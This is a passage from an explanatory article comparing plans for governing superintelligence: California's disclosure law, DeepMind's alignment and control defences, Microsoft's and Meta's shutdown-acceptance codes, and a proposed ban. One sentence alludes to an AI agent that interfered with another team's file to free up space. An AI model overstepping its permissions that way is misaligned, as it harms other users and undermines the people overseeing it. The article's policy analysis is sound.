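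SSI is exempt from the disclosure duty that would suit it best, which covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send California a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from models running inside the company. SSI plans to run its superintelligence internally before anyone else sees it. But the law measures size by revenue, so a lab that goes straight to superintelligence could build it before earning enough to count as large. Legislators had a good reason to spare small start-ups the paperwork, but they probably did not intend to exempt a company with $5 billion of chips.

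RAISE exempts SSI for the same reason, its lack of revenue. The European rules would not apply until SSI put a model on the EU market.

### More specific plans elsewhere

Other companies have been more specific, even though nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long research plan for AI at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. The Future of Life Institute summarises its approach to misalignment as two lines of defence. Developers try to train the model to have the right goals, and they add security measures that should limit the damage if the training fails. Before release, they would have to argue either that the model is unable to do serious harm or that their controls would catch it if it tried. This is still a plan for research, and it did not stop Google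 DeepMind from removing the promise to pause from its safety framework. But it is specific enough for a critic to say which step might fail, which is not possible with Musk's plan to make an AI curious.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. An agent that followed this code would have left the other team's file alone and reported that it could not free up enough space. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes how the company wants its models to behave rather than how they do. Meta has made a similar promise in its published framework for how its models should behave, which covers accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion.

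### A ban until scientists agree

The October 2025 statement sets a different standard for success, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry.

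The statement is clearer than the companies about who decides (scientists and the public) and what happens if the evidence is poor (nobody builds the system). It is just as vague as they are about how safe a system must be and what evidence would show that it is. It also does not specify how broad a consensus has to be. If scientists never agreed, a temporary ban would become permanent, and people would lose whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them. A defender would answer that it is better to wait while most experts still doubt that a technology can be controlled.

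The harder objection to a ban is enforcement, because it would have to hold in every country able to train such a system. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but no company offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depends on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

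Musk's plan would fail the statement's test even if it produced a safe superintelligence, because he does not expect people to be able to control one. Zuckerberg could not count the millions of people who have downloaded Muse as public support, because someone can want a helpful assistant without agreeing that anybody should build a superintelligence. SSI might come closest to passing the technical part of the test if Sutskever is right about generalisation, but it would have to publish enough for other scientists to check its work before they could reach a consensus.
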